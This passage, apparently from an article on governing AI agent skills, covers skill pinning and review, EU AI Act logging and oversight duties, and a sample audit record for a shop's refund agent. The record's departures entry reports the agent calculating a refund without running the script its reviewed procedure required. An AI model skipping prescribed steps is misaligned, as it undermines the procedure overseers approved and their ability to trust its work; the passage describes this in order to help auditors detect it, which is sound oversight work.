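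*gh skill* (Vaughan, 2026) explains how GitHub's command-line tool lets a user inspect a skill before installing it and then pin it to one version. Pinning blocks corrections as well as unreviewed changes, and it doesn't control instructions or code that the skill downloads while it runs. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, advises giving each skill an owner and a regular review, since a skill goes out of date when the policy or system behind it changes. For example, the shop's return skill could pass review in March and be wrong in April because the refund period had changed.

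### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires logging and oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once these duties apply, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and the organisation using it must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. People must be able to understand and override the system's output, and to stop the system. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside this class.

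The Act's duties depend on what a system is for, so a hiring agent would need logs and a human overseer whether its user chose a predefined skill or typed an open-ended goal. A reviewed skill could help the overseer understand what the agent should be doing, but it wouldn't replace the logs.

### A minimal audit record

Xiong and Zhang suggest that registries show which version a reviewer examined, what evidence she used, when she did it, and whether the result came from a person or a scanner. That documents the file. An auditor who wants to check one refund also needs a record of the run, which could be as short as this:

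| Entry | Example for the water bottle | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Handle this return", from the shop's manager, 9 November | Harness |
| Procedure | process-return, version 7, with a digital fingerprint of its files; reviewed 3 November; loaded at 10:38 | Harness and review record |
| Permissions | Read orders; refund up to $50 to the original card | Host's settings at the time |
| Steps taken | Found the customer, fetched the order, calculated $18, paid $18 | Log of tool calls |
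| Departures | Calculated the sum without running refund_sum.py | Comparison of the log with version 7 |
| Approvals | Customer agreed to $18 at 10:41; the skill required no approval from staff | Conversation |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the files, so the auditor can tell if anyone has changed them since the review. The permissions have to be the ones in force at the time of the run, because the shop may have raised the limit since then. The approvals entry should name whoever approved, because an automated reply isn't a person's consent.

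If the manager had delegated by goal, the procedure entry would be "none", and the departures entry could cover only the permissions and any limits he had stated.

For a procedure, the departures entry is the most likely to mislead, because a blank could mean either that the agent followed every step or that nobody compared the log with the skill. The record should use different words for the two cases.
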